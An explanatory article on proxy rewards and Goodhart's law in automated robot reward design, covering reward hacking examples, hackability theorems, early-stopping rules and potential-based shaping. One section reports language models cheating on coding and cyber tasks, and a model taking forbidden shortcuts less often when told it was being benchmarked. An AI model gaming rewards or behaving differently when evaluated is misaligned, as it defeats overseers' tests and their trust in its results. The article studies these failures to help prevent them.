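# Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law in automated reward design for robots

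## What are proxy rewards and automated reward search?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that acts, by giving it a number after every action and adjusting its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Engineers have used it to train four-legged robots to cross rough ground and robot hands to handle objects. Someone has to write the reward function, the formula or code that computes the number. The intended task is what the engineers want the robot to do, including how it should do it, and they may never have written it down in full. The reward function is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the intended task.

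Writing a good reward function is slow, and engineers increasingly leave it to a program, lately one built on a language model. The program proposes many reward functions, trains a robot on each and keeps the one whose robot performs best. To compare the robots, it needs a separate score, which, like the reward, is a proxy for the intended task. A robot can do well on either measure without doing the task as people intended.

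### Training a robot on a number

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a simulated humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. At each time step, the simulator supplies a state, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds and the positions of the package and the target. The robot's policy is a learned rule that turns the state into an action, such as a set of joint torques. The simulator then calculates how everything moves, the reward function produces a number, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run.

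Training tries to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on building reward functions from reusable modules, gives the usual formula:

$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward function, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs, since starting positions and other details vary. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A new policy acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm runs it, estimates which actions led to higher returns, shifts the policy towards those actions and repeats. For their tabletop robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues ran this process for 50 million steps,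 using 2,048 simulated environments.

Packages and gentleness enter the formula only through $R$, which tends to capture them only partly. $R$ returns a single number, but the humanoid has to keep its balance, reach the package, make contact and push smoothly. Lee and colleagues point out that too much weight on any one of these aims destabilises the behaviour. Some aims are also hard to measure. A simulator can compute the exact distance between package and target, but it has no ready-made variable for "gently".

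The simplest reward for a delivery robot would be 1 for a delivered package and 0 for anything else. But a robot that has just started training almost never delivers a package, so nearly every run scores 0 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards, such as one for getting closer to the package. This is called reward shaping. Each added term is another guess about what good behaviour looks like, and the guesses are often poor. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

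An example with invented numbers shows how a reasonable-looking reward can favour behaviour its designers don't want. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot earns 0.2 for every step with its hands on the package, plus 1 for every step with the package in the target area, with no discounting. A robot that does the job properly reaches the package at step 100, pushes it into the target area by step 600 and stays there with its hands on it. It collects 900 × 0.2 = 180 for contact and 400 for delivery, a total of 580. Another robot grabs the package at step 100 and throws it at step 150, and the package lands in the target area at step 200. This robot collects 10 for contact and 800 for delivery, a total of 810. Training will favour the throw, even though the code has no errors and both terms of the reward describe something the designers want.

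### Goodhart's law and the boat race

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is the usual wording of Goodhart's law. It takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In robot training the measure is the reward function, and the learning algorithm pushes on it for millions of steps. When the result is a policy that scores well on the specified reward while doing badly at the intended task, researchers speak of reward hacking. (There are stricter, mathematical definitions too.)

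The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and trained a program to play.

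The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than it could have by completing the course, and on average 20% higher than human players.

When people play a racing game, a high score and a well-run race go together, because nearly all players try to finish the race. OpenAI makes a similar point when it suggests learning from human demonstrations as a remedy. But a learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, including strategies that people don't use. In CoastRunners, the highest-scoring strategy did not produce a well-run race.

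DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of faulty reward shaping, in which the targets were intermediate rewards meant to help the boat make progress but changed which policy was optimal. Shaping rewards can do this unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that they reward the change in some quantity, such as the distance left to the finish line. A boat then gains reward by moving forward and loses the same amount by moving back, so (discounting aside) a closed loop gives no net reward. In CoastRunners, the boat could collect reward from the targets again on every lap.

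According to OpenAI's account, the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark meant to measure how good learning systems are at racing games. The game's score was therefore used both to train the program and to judge the result, which matters for automated search. The burning boat scored higher than a human player, so the score gave no sign of the failure that was obvious from watching the boat.

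### A loop inside a loop

Policy training takes one fixed reward function and finds a policy for it. Reward search adds an outer loop that also changes the reward. A program proposes a batch of candidate rewards, trains a policy on each, then runs each policy and gives it a fitness score, such as its success rate or forward speed. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and builds the next batch from it. In early versions, people wrote a reward template and the search only tuned its parameters, while in Eureka and its successors a language model writes the reward code.

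The reward design problem puts this arrangement into symbols. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies it to humanoid walking, states it as a tuple of four things. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A}, F \rangle$$

$M$ is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which one state follows from another. In practice this is the simulator without its reward. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions open to the search. $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\mathcal{A}(R)$. $F$ is the fitness function, which takes a policy and returns a number. The objective is to find

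$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

The search picks a reward function, trains a policy on it, and scores the policy with $F$. Its goal is to find the reward function whose policy scores highest. Each evaluation requires a training run. The search can access $F$ only by running policies and observing their scores, so a low score doesn't show what went wrong.

The idea goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which covers animals as well as machines. For animals, the fitness function corresponds to reproductive success. An animal learns from things like food and pain rather than from its number of surviving descendants, which it would find out far too late to be useful. Evolution has selected for animals whose inner rewards lead them to behave in ways that leave descendants. Reward and fitness are therefore different quantities, and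 a good reward produces fit behaviour in a particular kind of learner in a particular world.

Robot training has a similar reason to keep the reward separate from the fitness score, which is often too sparse to train on. In the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks that Ma and colleagues used, the fitness score was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the search had to find a shaped reward that would train a policy to succeed. *R^2E* (2026), another reward search system, makes the separation explicit. Its outer loop uses the fitness score to select rewards, and its inner loop neither observes the score nor optimises it directly, so the score affects behaviour only through the choice of reward.

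Ma and colleagues call $F$ the "ground-truth" reward function. The name is reasonable within their formalism, where maximizing $F$ solves the problem by definition, but it can mislead in other contexts because somebody had to write $F$ too.

### An exploited reward and a satisfied fitness score

Changing one line of code in the invented package reward could make the run end as soon as the package arrives. A robot that delivers the package at step 600 would then get 100 for contact and 1 for delivery. A robot that walks up, puts its hands on the package and stands still until step 1,000 would get 180. It could get 181 by tipping the package over the line on the last step, but one extra point is a very weak training signal, so training is likely to produce a robot that keeps its hands on the package and stands still.

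This failure happens during policy training, when the policy exploits the reward. Reward search has a good chance of dealing with it. The motionless robot delivers no packages, so its fitness score is 0, and the search drops the candidate reward that produced it in favour of one that gets packages delivered. If someone had run a reward search on CoastRunners with finishing position as the fitness score, the search would presumably have rejected the reward that kept the boat circling in the lagoon.

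A reward that teaches the robot to throw the package is harder to filter out. The package ends up in the target area, so a fitness score that checks only for delivery is 1, the same as for the robot that pushes. Reward search can therefore fail by selecting a reward that satisfies the fitness score but not the intended task. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on the package task, the humanoid threw the package to its target. Proposing more candidates would not by itself have helped, because a delivery check scores a reliable throw the same as a careful push.

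Designers can sometimes write a better fitness score, for instance by adding a limit on how fast the package may move. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on a racing game, argues that a fitness metric can be as hard to design as a reward function, since success may be too vague or too complex to define numerically. Its search has no access to a fitness function. Lee and colleagues replace $F(\pi)$ with a score $S(\pi, I)$, which measures how well the policy's behaviour matches a written instruction $I$. A vision-language model, which takes in images or video along with text, assigns the score based on the robot's recorded behaviour. This score can detect a throw that the delivery check misses, but it is still a proxy for what people want, and its reliability depends on how accurately the model judges the behaviour.

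### Reward hacking in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning also hack their rewards, and there was plenty of evidence of this in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit of one Claude model's coding runs, in which 63% of the successful solutions were judged to have retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The newest models look better. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat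 Far Less Than Rivals*). However, low rates on a test may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark.

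## When does optimising a proxy harm the intended goal?

Suppose a robot that has to push a package to a target can behave in three ways, each with two invented scores, a proxy reward and a true reward. The true reward measures the intended task exactly. Nobody has a true reward function for a real robot, but we can't define harm without assuming one.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
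| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Push the package | 8 | 8 |
| Throw the package | 10 | 2 |

Throwing the package delivers it sooner, which raises the proxy reward, but also damages it, which the proxy doesn't measure. Across the three behaviours, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.54, and an engineer who checked the proxy this way might well be satisfied with it. The proxy correctly ranks pushing and throwing above doing nothing, but it wrongly ranks throwing above pushing. Training to maximise the proxy therefore favours throwing.

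If the robot's arms were too weak to throw, the same proxy would be perfect. So whether a proxy is safe to maximise depends partly on which policies the robot can learn.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

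$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. The package proxy is hackable because of pushing and throwing.

A proxy is "unhackable" if raising it never lowers the true reward. This doesn't guarantee that the behaviour with the highest proxy reward is good, because the proxy can score a good behaviour and a worse one equally. For example, a delivery check might give 1 for a push, 1 for a throw and 0 for doing nothing. It is unhackable on these three behaviours because it never scores a worse behaviour above a better one, but it gives training no reason to choose the push over the throw.

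Even this weak guarantee fails once the robot can randomise. A robot that flips a coin at the start of each run, pushing on heads and standing still on tails, averages 0.5 on the delivery check and 4 in true reward. A robot that always throws gets 1 on the check and 2 in true reward, so throwing beats the coin flip on the proxy but has a lower true reward.

The general argument works the same way. Mix the best policy (pushing) with the worst (doing nothing) in every proportion from 0 to 100%. In true reward, throwing is worth the same as pushing 25% of the time. On the delivery check, it is worth the same as pushing 100% of the time. Any mix strictly between 25% and 100% therefore beats throwing on one measure and loses to it on the other. The only escape is for the two percentages to coincide for every policy, and in that case the two reward functions rank all policies identically. (The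 coin-flipping robot has to remember its toss. For policies that look only at the current state, Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof, based on the fact that return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.)

By their theorem, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same return or the two rank every policy the same way. A non-constant proxy that is coarser than the true reward is therefore never safe to maximise over this set. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because the proof only requires room for small continuous adjustments in every direction, and both sets still have it.

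An unhackable proxy can exist when the robot chooses from a finite list of policies. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until some pair of policies is about to reverse order. The pair ties at that point, and the reward function that produces the tie can serve as the proxy. This method fails when the robot can also mix policies continuously, because some other pair has already reversed by then. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction to the finite result, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies (how often each one takes each action in each state) lie on a single line.

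Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a household robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If every room is truly worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

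The theorem should worry an engineer less than it first seems to, because it rules out one kind of safety guarantee without establishing how often optimising a proxy causes harm. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever reach either policy. The definition also covers policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Under a later definition, used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs when maximising a correlated proxy leaves the robot worse off than a reference policy would.

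### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy that used to track a goal stops tracking it under optimisation. These mechanisms often occur together. Most of the robot examples here are invented.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \text{noise}$. Suppose a robot arm rates a thousand possible grasps by a noisy estimate of how firmly each will hold, and takes the top one. That grasp is probably good, but its estimate is probably too high. If true firmness and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a grasp that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four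 to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the score. These claims are compatible, because the top score will tend to be too high, but in this model the top-scoring grasp still has the highest expected firmness. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. For robots the doubt seems fair, since this kind of noise makes optimisation less useful but not harmful.

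*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation moves the robot into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a reward function penalises contact force, but the force sensor reads correctly only up to 50 newtons and shows 50 for anything above. The penalty tracks the force well in ordinary pushing, but a robot that hits the package with 500 newtons receives the same penalty as one that pushes with 50. In a real case from work that Skalse and colleagues cite, stronger optimisation in Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, led to a cartwheel that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

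*Causal* failure occurs when a robot increases the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In recordings of successful deliveries, the robot's hands end up at the target whenever the package does, because carrying moves both. A designer who rewards hand position may get a robot that walks to the target empty-handed. Its hand position is not extreme, but moving the hands to the target doesn't move the package unless the robot is carrying it.

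*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a sweeping robot that earns reward for each gram of dirt it collects might tip out its bin and sweep the dirt up again. It is unclear, though, whether a trained policy counts as an agent with goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) expected no adversarial effects in its experiments because its language models weren't powerful enough for such strategies. The sweeping robot could equally be called a causal failure, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category.

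The thrown package is probably an example of extremal Goodhart, if the designers had only seen packages being pushed when they decided that faster delivery was better. But no one can tell from that label when in training the harm begins.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, answer that with geometry. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Return is then a weighted sum:

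$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The achievable occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid, with deterministic policies at its corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the goal of training is to move the policy as far as possible in that direction.

The package problem is small enough to work out by hand. Treat it as one decision with three options, so that $\eta$ is just the probability of each option. The solid is then a triangle, with one behaviour at each corner. Within the triangle, the direction of the proxy and the direction of the true reward are about 57° apart. (The cosine of 57° is 0.54, the correlation from before. In this simple case they are the same calculation.)

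Start with a policy that picks each behaviour a third of the time, and always move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Nothing | Push | Throw | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Reaching the edge | 0% | 44% | 56% | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At first, the robot raises both the proxy and the true reward by reducing how often it does nothing. Once the probability of doing nothing reaches zero, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing pushes with throws, so the true reward falls from then on.

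The same thing happens in larger problems. While the policy is in the interior of the solid, an angle below 90° between the reward functions guarantees that raising the proxy also raises the true reward. When the path hits a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may either lower the true reward or keep raising it. The path can hit many walls, and each turn carries a risk. The risk is smaller when the angle between the reward functions is small. It grows along the path because the proxy gains less per unit of distance, which means the path is closer to perpendicular to the direction the proxy favours.

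To measure how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial problems: grids, a walk along a cliff, branching trees and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies increasingly far from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That is often enough to take seriously, but the figure depends on how they sampled the problems. Their proxies are blends of random numbers, whereas people who write rewards for robots make particular kinds of mistakes. The figure also includes every drop, however small.

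### Stopping before the fall

If the trouble starts at a turn, training could stop there. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this that requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the unknown true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

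The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in the next step. On the right, $MR_1$ is the part of the proxy that lies within the solid, so its length is the largest possible gain per unit of distance. When the next step gains less than $\sin\theta$ times that maximum, further training would reduce the reward under at least one true reward function within the allowed angle.

In the package triangle, the proxy gains about 7.5 per unit of distance before the edge and 1.4 after it. With $\theta$ at 57°, the threshold is about 6.3, so the rule stops training exactly at the edge. The robot still throws 56% of the time and earns a true reward of 4.7, when 8 was available. The rule prevents the decline in true reward, but it doesn't lead the robot to push, because increasing the proxy doesn't favour pushing.

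The rule prevented every drop in true reward when Karwowski and colleagues applied it to their artificial problems. However, it has to stop training early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and most of those would have kept rising. On average, it lost about 10% of the true reward in the random problems and 44% in the cliff problems. The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of $\theta$. An engineer who believed that the package proxy was within 10° of the true reward would set the threshold at 1.3, and training would continue all the way to the throw.

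### When rare errors dominate

Engineers more often use another kind of restraint, which is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that optimising a proxy can fail completely, depending on how the errors in the reward are distributed. It defines the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper studies language models trained on human feedback, but the problem is easy to picture in a simulator.

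Suppose a physics glitch sometimes flings the robot forward, and the reward function counts this as progress. One version of the glitch is worth 1,000 points and happens once in a billion runs. A policy that makes it happen once in 100 runs gains 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting policy. A bigger version is worth a million points and happens once in $10^{18}$ runs. Making it happen once in 100,000 runs also gains 10 points on average, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With a heavy tail, there is always a bigger and rarer glitch, so a policy can collect any amount of reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, without improving at the task. If the rarity of glitches grew exponentially with their size, the KL divergence would stay near 10 in both cases, and the KL penalty would limit how much reward the policy could gain from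 them.

The KL penalty isn't the only casualty. Kwa and colleagues also look at simply keeping outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold $t$, and raising $t$. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected true value of what remains goes back to the starting average:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

When a proxy's error has a heavy enough tail, almost everything that scores above a very high threshold does so because of error. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the error's tail, but its bad case is worse. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's,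 proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

These results show that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring nonsense text also had little success. Using the best example 1% of the time would add over 13 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by only about 0.03.

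Light-tailed error is not enough to guarantee that optimising a proxy is safe. The guarantee also requires error and true value to be independent. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors are light-tailed but occur only when true value is mediocre. Very high proxy scores then come only from mediocre outcomes, and optimisation leads to an average true value of zero.

One suggested remedy is a bounded reward. Capping the reward per step would fix the flying robot example, but not the package example, where throwing the package scores 10, the alternative scores 8, and neither score is an outlier.

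### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide early experimental evidence on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies, which they sorted into three kinds, for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They then trained agents on these proxies and measured a true reward that was not used in training.

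| Kind | How the proxy differs from the true reward | In the package task | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Same aims, wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for rough handling | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same idea | Package speed in place of delivery time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | Right quantity, measured in too small an area or time | Force measured only near the target | 1 of 1 |

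There are too few cases to tell from the last column which kind is most dangerous. Some verdicts also depend on a choice of true reward that people could dispute. For example, the larger networks in the insulin task reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but this counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment.

Making an agent more capable can lower its true reward. Pan and colleagues enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the proxy was average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp,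 so the people in those cars never reached their destinations. Average speed still rose because most of the cars were already on the highway.

The package example helps explain why the harm can appear suddenly. A network too small to coordinate a throw pushes the package instead, scoring 8 on both the proxy and the true reward. A slightly larger network that can throw scores 10 on the proxy but only 2 on the true reward. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the smaller network's results, which is why Pan and colleagues argue against relying on trends and propose detectors for anomalous policies. They also found that proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most cases, even for trained policies that were hacking the proxy, so a strong correlation is weak evidence of safety.

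Training length and control precision also mattered, along with network size. In the Atari game, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the tally of nine lists the game's misweighted proxy as harmless. Giving the traffic agents finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

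These networks were small and date from 2022. Later work has kept the categories but complicated the trend. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still refers to the three kinds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models, where proxy and quality agree early on but diverge in unfamiliar situations. But the low cheating rates Gray Swan reported for some of the most capable language models suggest that more capability doesn't always mean more hacking, though those models differ in much besides capability.

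Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of a reward error also depends on where training starts. In a simplified model of language-model training, they prove that an error on an output the starting policy almost never produces has a negligible effect. An error can even help when a mediocre output is much more likely at first than the best one. Training can get stuck on the mediocre output for a very long time, and scoring it too low steers the policy past it. For a robot, resting its hands on the package and going no further might be a comparable trap. In their proof, the output must be exponentially rarer at the start for its error to remain negligible as training gets longer. A mistaken reward for throwing may therefore have little effect on a robot that never throws at the start if training is short, but still cause harm if training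 is long.

### Where real robots break the assumptions

Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al. assume finitely many states and actions. A robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously, so even its set of deterministic policies is infinite, and the guarantee that some useful unhackable proxy exists doesn't cover it. Both papers also assume that reward depends only on the current state and action. Whether a push was gentle may depend on how the force changed over the last second, and the designer would have to add that history to the state.

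The stopping rule needs occupancy measures and an upper limit on the angle. Engineers can estimate occupancy from sampled runs, though this takes resources and the estimates are noisy. The angle is harder to estimate because it measures how far the proxy is from a reward function that nobody has written down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of behaviour, which could work if the experts see enough of the behaviour to judge it. If the designers never thought of throwing and the robot hasn't thrown anything yet, the estimate will be too small, and the rule may then give no protection.

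Kwa and colleagues' proof about the KL penalty assumes that actions have predictable results and that reward depends only on a run's final state. Both assumptions hold for a language model writing a text. A robot on a slippery floor violates the first, and a robot that collects reward at every step generally violates the second. Their threshold results don't need either assumption, but they do need error to be independent of true value. The package task doesn't meet that condition, because the throw that inflates the proxy also damages the package.

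This theory also assumes the physics is correct, but most robots learn in a simulator whose friction and contact forces are slightly wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the definition of hackability to pairs of simulators instead of pairs of reward functions: policy A scores higher than policy B in one simulator and lower in the other. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and, unlike with reward functions, restricting the robot to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that they can be avoided. Even with a perfect reward function, training on a simulated floor with too much grip could select the worse of two ways to push.

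## How do hand-written robot rewards go wrong?

A reward that pays only for success leaves fewer loopholes than a shaped one, but a robot may never learn anything from it.

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random will sometimes lift a brick, and if it starts with a brick in its grip it will sometimes stack it. A success-only reward was enough to teach either skill separately. But random movement hardly ever produces a grasp followed by a stack, and with this reward the arm never learned the full task. Popov and colleagues then added intermediate rewards:

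| What earned reward, per step | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Bricks stacked (1) | No progress |
| Also: brick grasped (0.25) | To grasp, very slowly |
| Also: fingers close to the brick (0.125) | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also: smooth terms for approaching the brick, then the stacking site | The full task |

The arm succeeded at this task only with shaping, which is why engineers keep using it. But the added terms also let the arm earn reward without stacking anything. In one version, it held on to the brick because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, it flipped the brick over.

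The published reward counts a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that only a held brick can be that high. The flip happened because, at one point while designing the reward, Popov and colleagues measured height from the wrong point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the DeepMind article that also discusses the boat race, describes the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning a brick upside down raises that face and is much easier than picking the brick up.

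The obvious fix is to correct the reference point, though Popov and colleagues don't spell one out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of a finished stack, in which the brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

To avoid shaping, Popov and colleagues started each training run at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack. Success was then often only a few steps away, so the success-only reward was enough. Every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps. This method requires either an existing controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

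### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (Circles of the right size are also very stable on a bicycle.)

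Circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points. After 17 laps the circling bicycle has earned more than 1,000 points, and it can keep earning until the run ends. Taking away a point for every metre lost fixes this, because a full lap then earns nothing.

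### When shaping is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem states that adding $F$ to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The condition is also necessary, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note: a designer who knows nothing about the task's physics or its original reward gets the guarantee only from shaping of this form.

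Suppose the bicycle rides a loop that takes it from 100 metres from its goal to 90, then to 80, then back to 100. Without discounting, the three moves earn +10, +10 and −20, which add up to zero. Under the faulty reward they earned +10, +10 and 0, so every lap earned 20.

With discounting, a single lap no longer adds up to exactly zero, but the same cancellation works over a whole run of $T$ steps:

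$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In potential-based shaping, the robot gains each state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on leaving, so only the first and last states affect the total shaping reward. The robot can't change its starting state, so if the last state's contribution is zero, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the policies' ranking. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the original and shaped rewards are then unhackable with respect to each other.

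With a grasping bonus in potential form, even one with the wrong reference point, the brick-stacking arm would have gained reward for flipping the brick and lost it later. Stacking would have remained the best policy, though the arm might still have wasted time on flips early in training.

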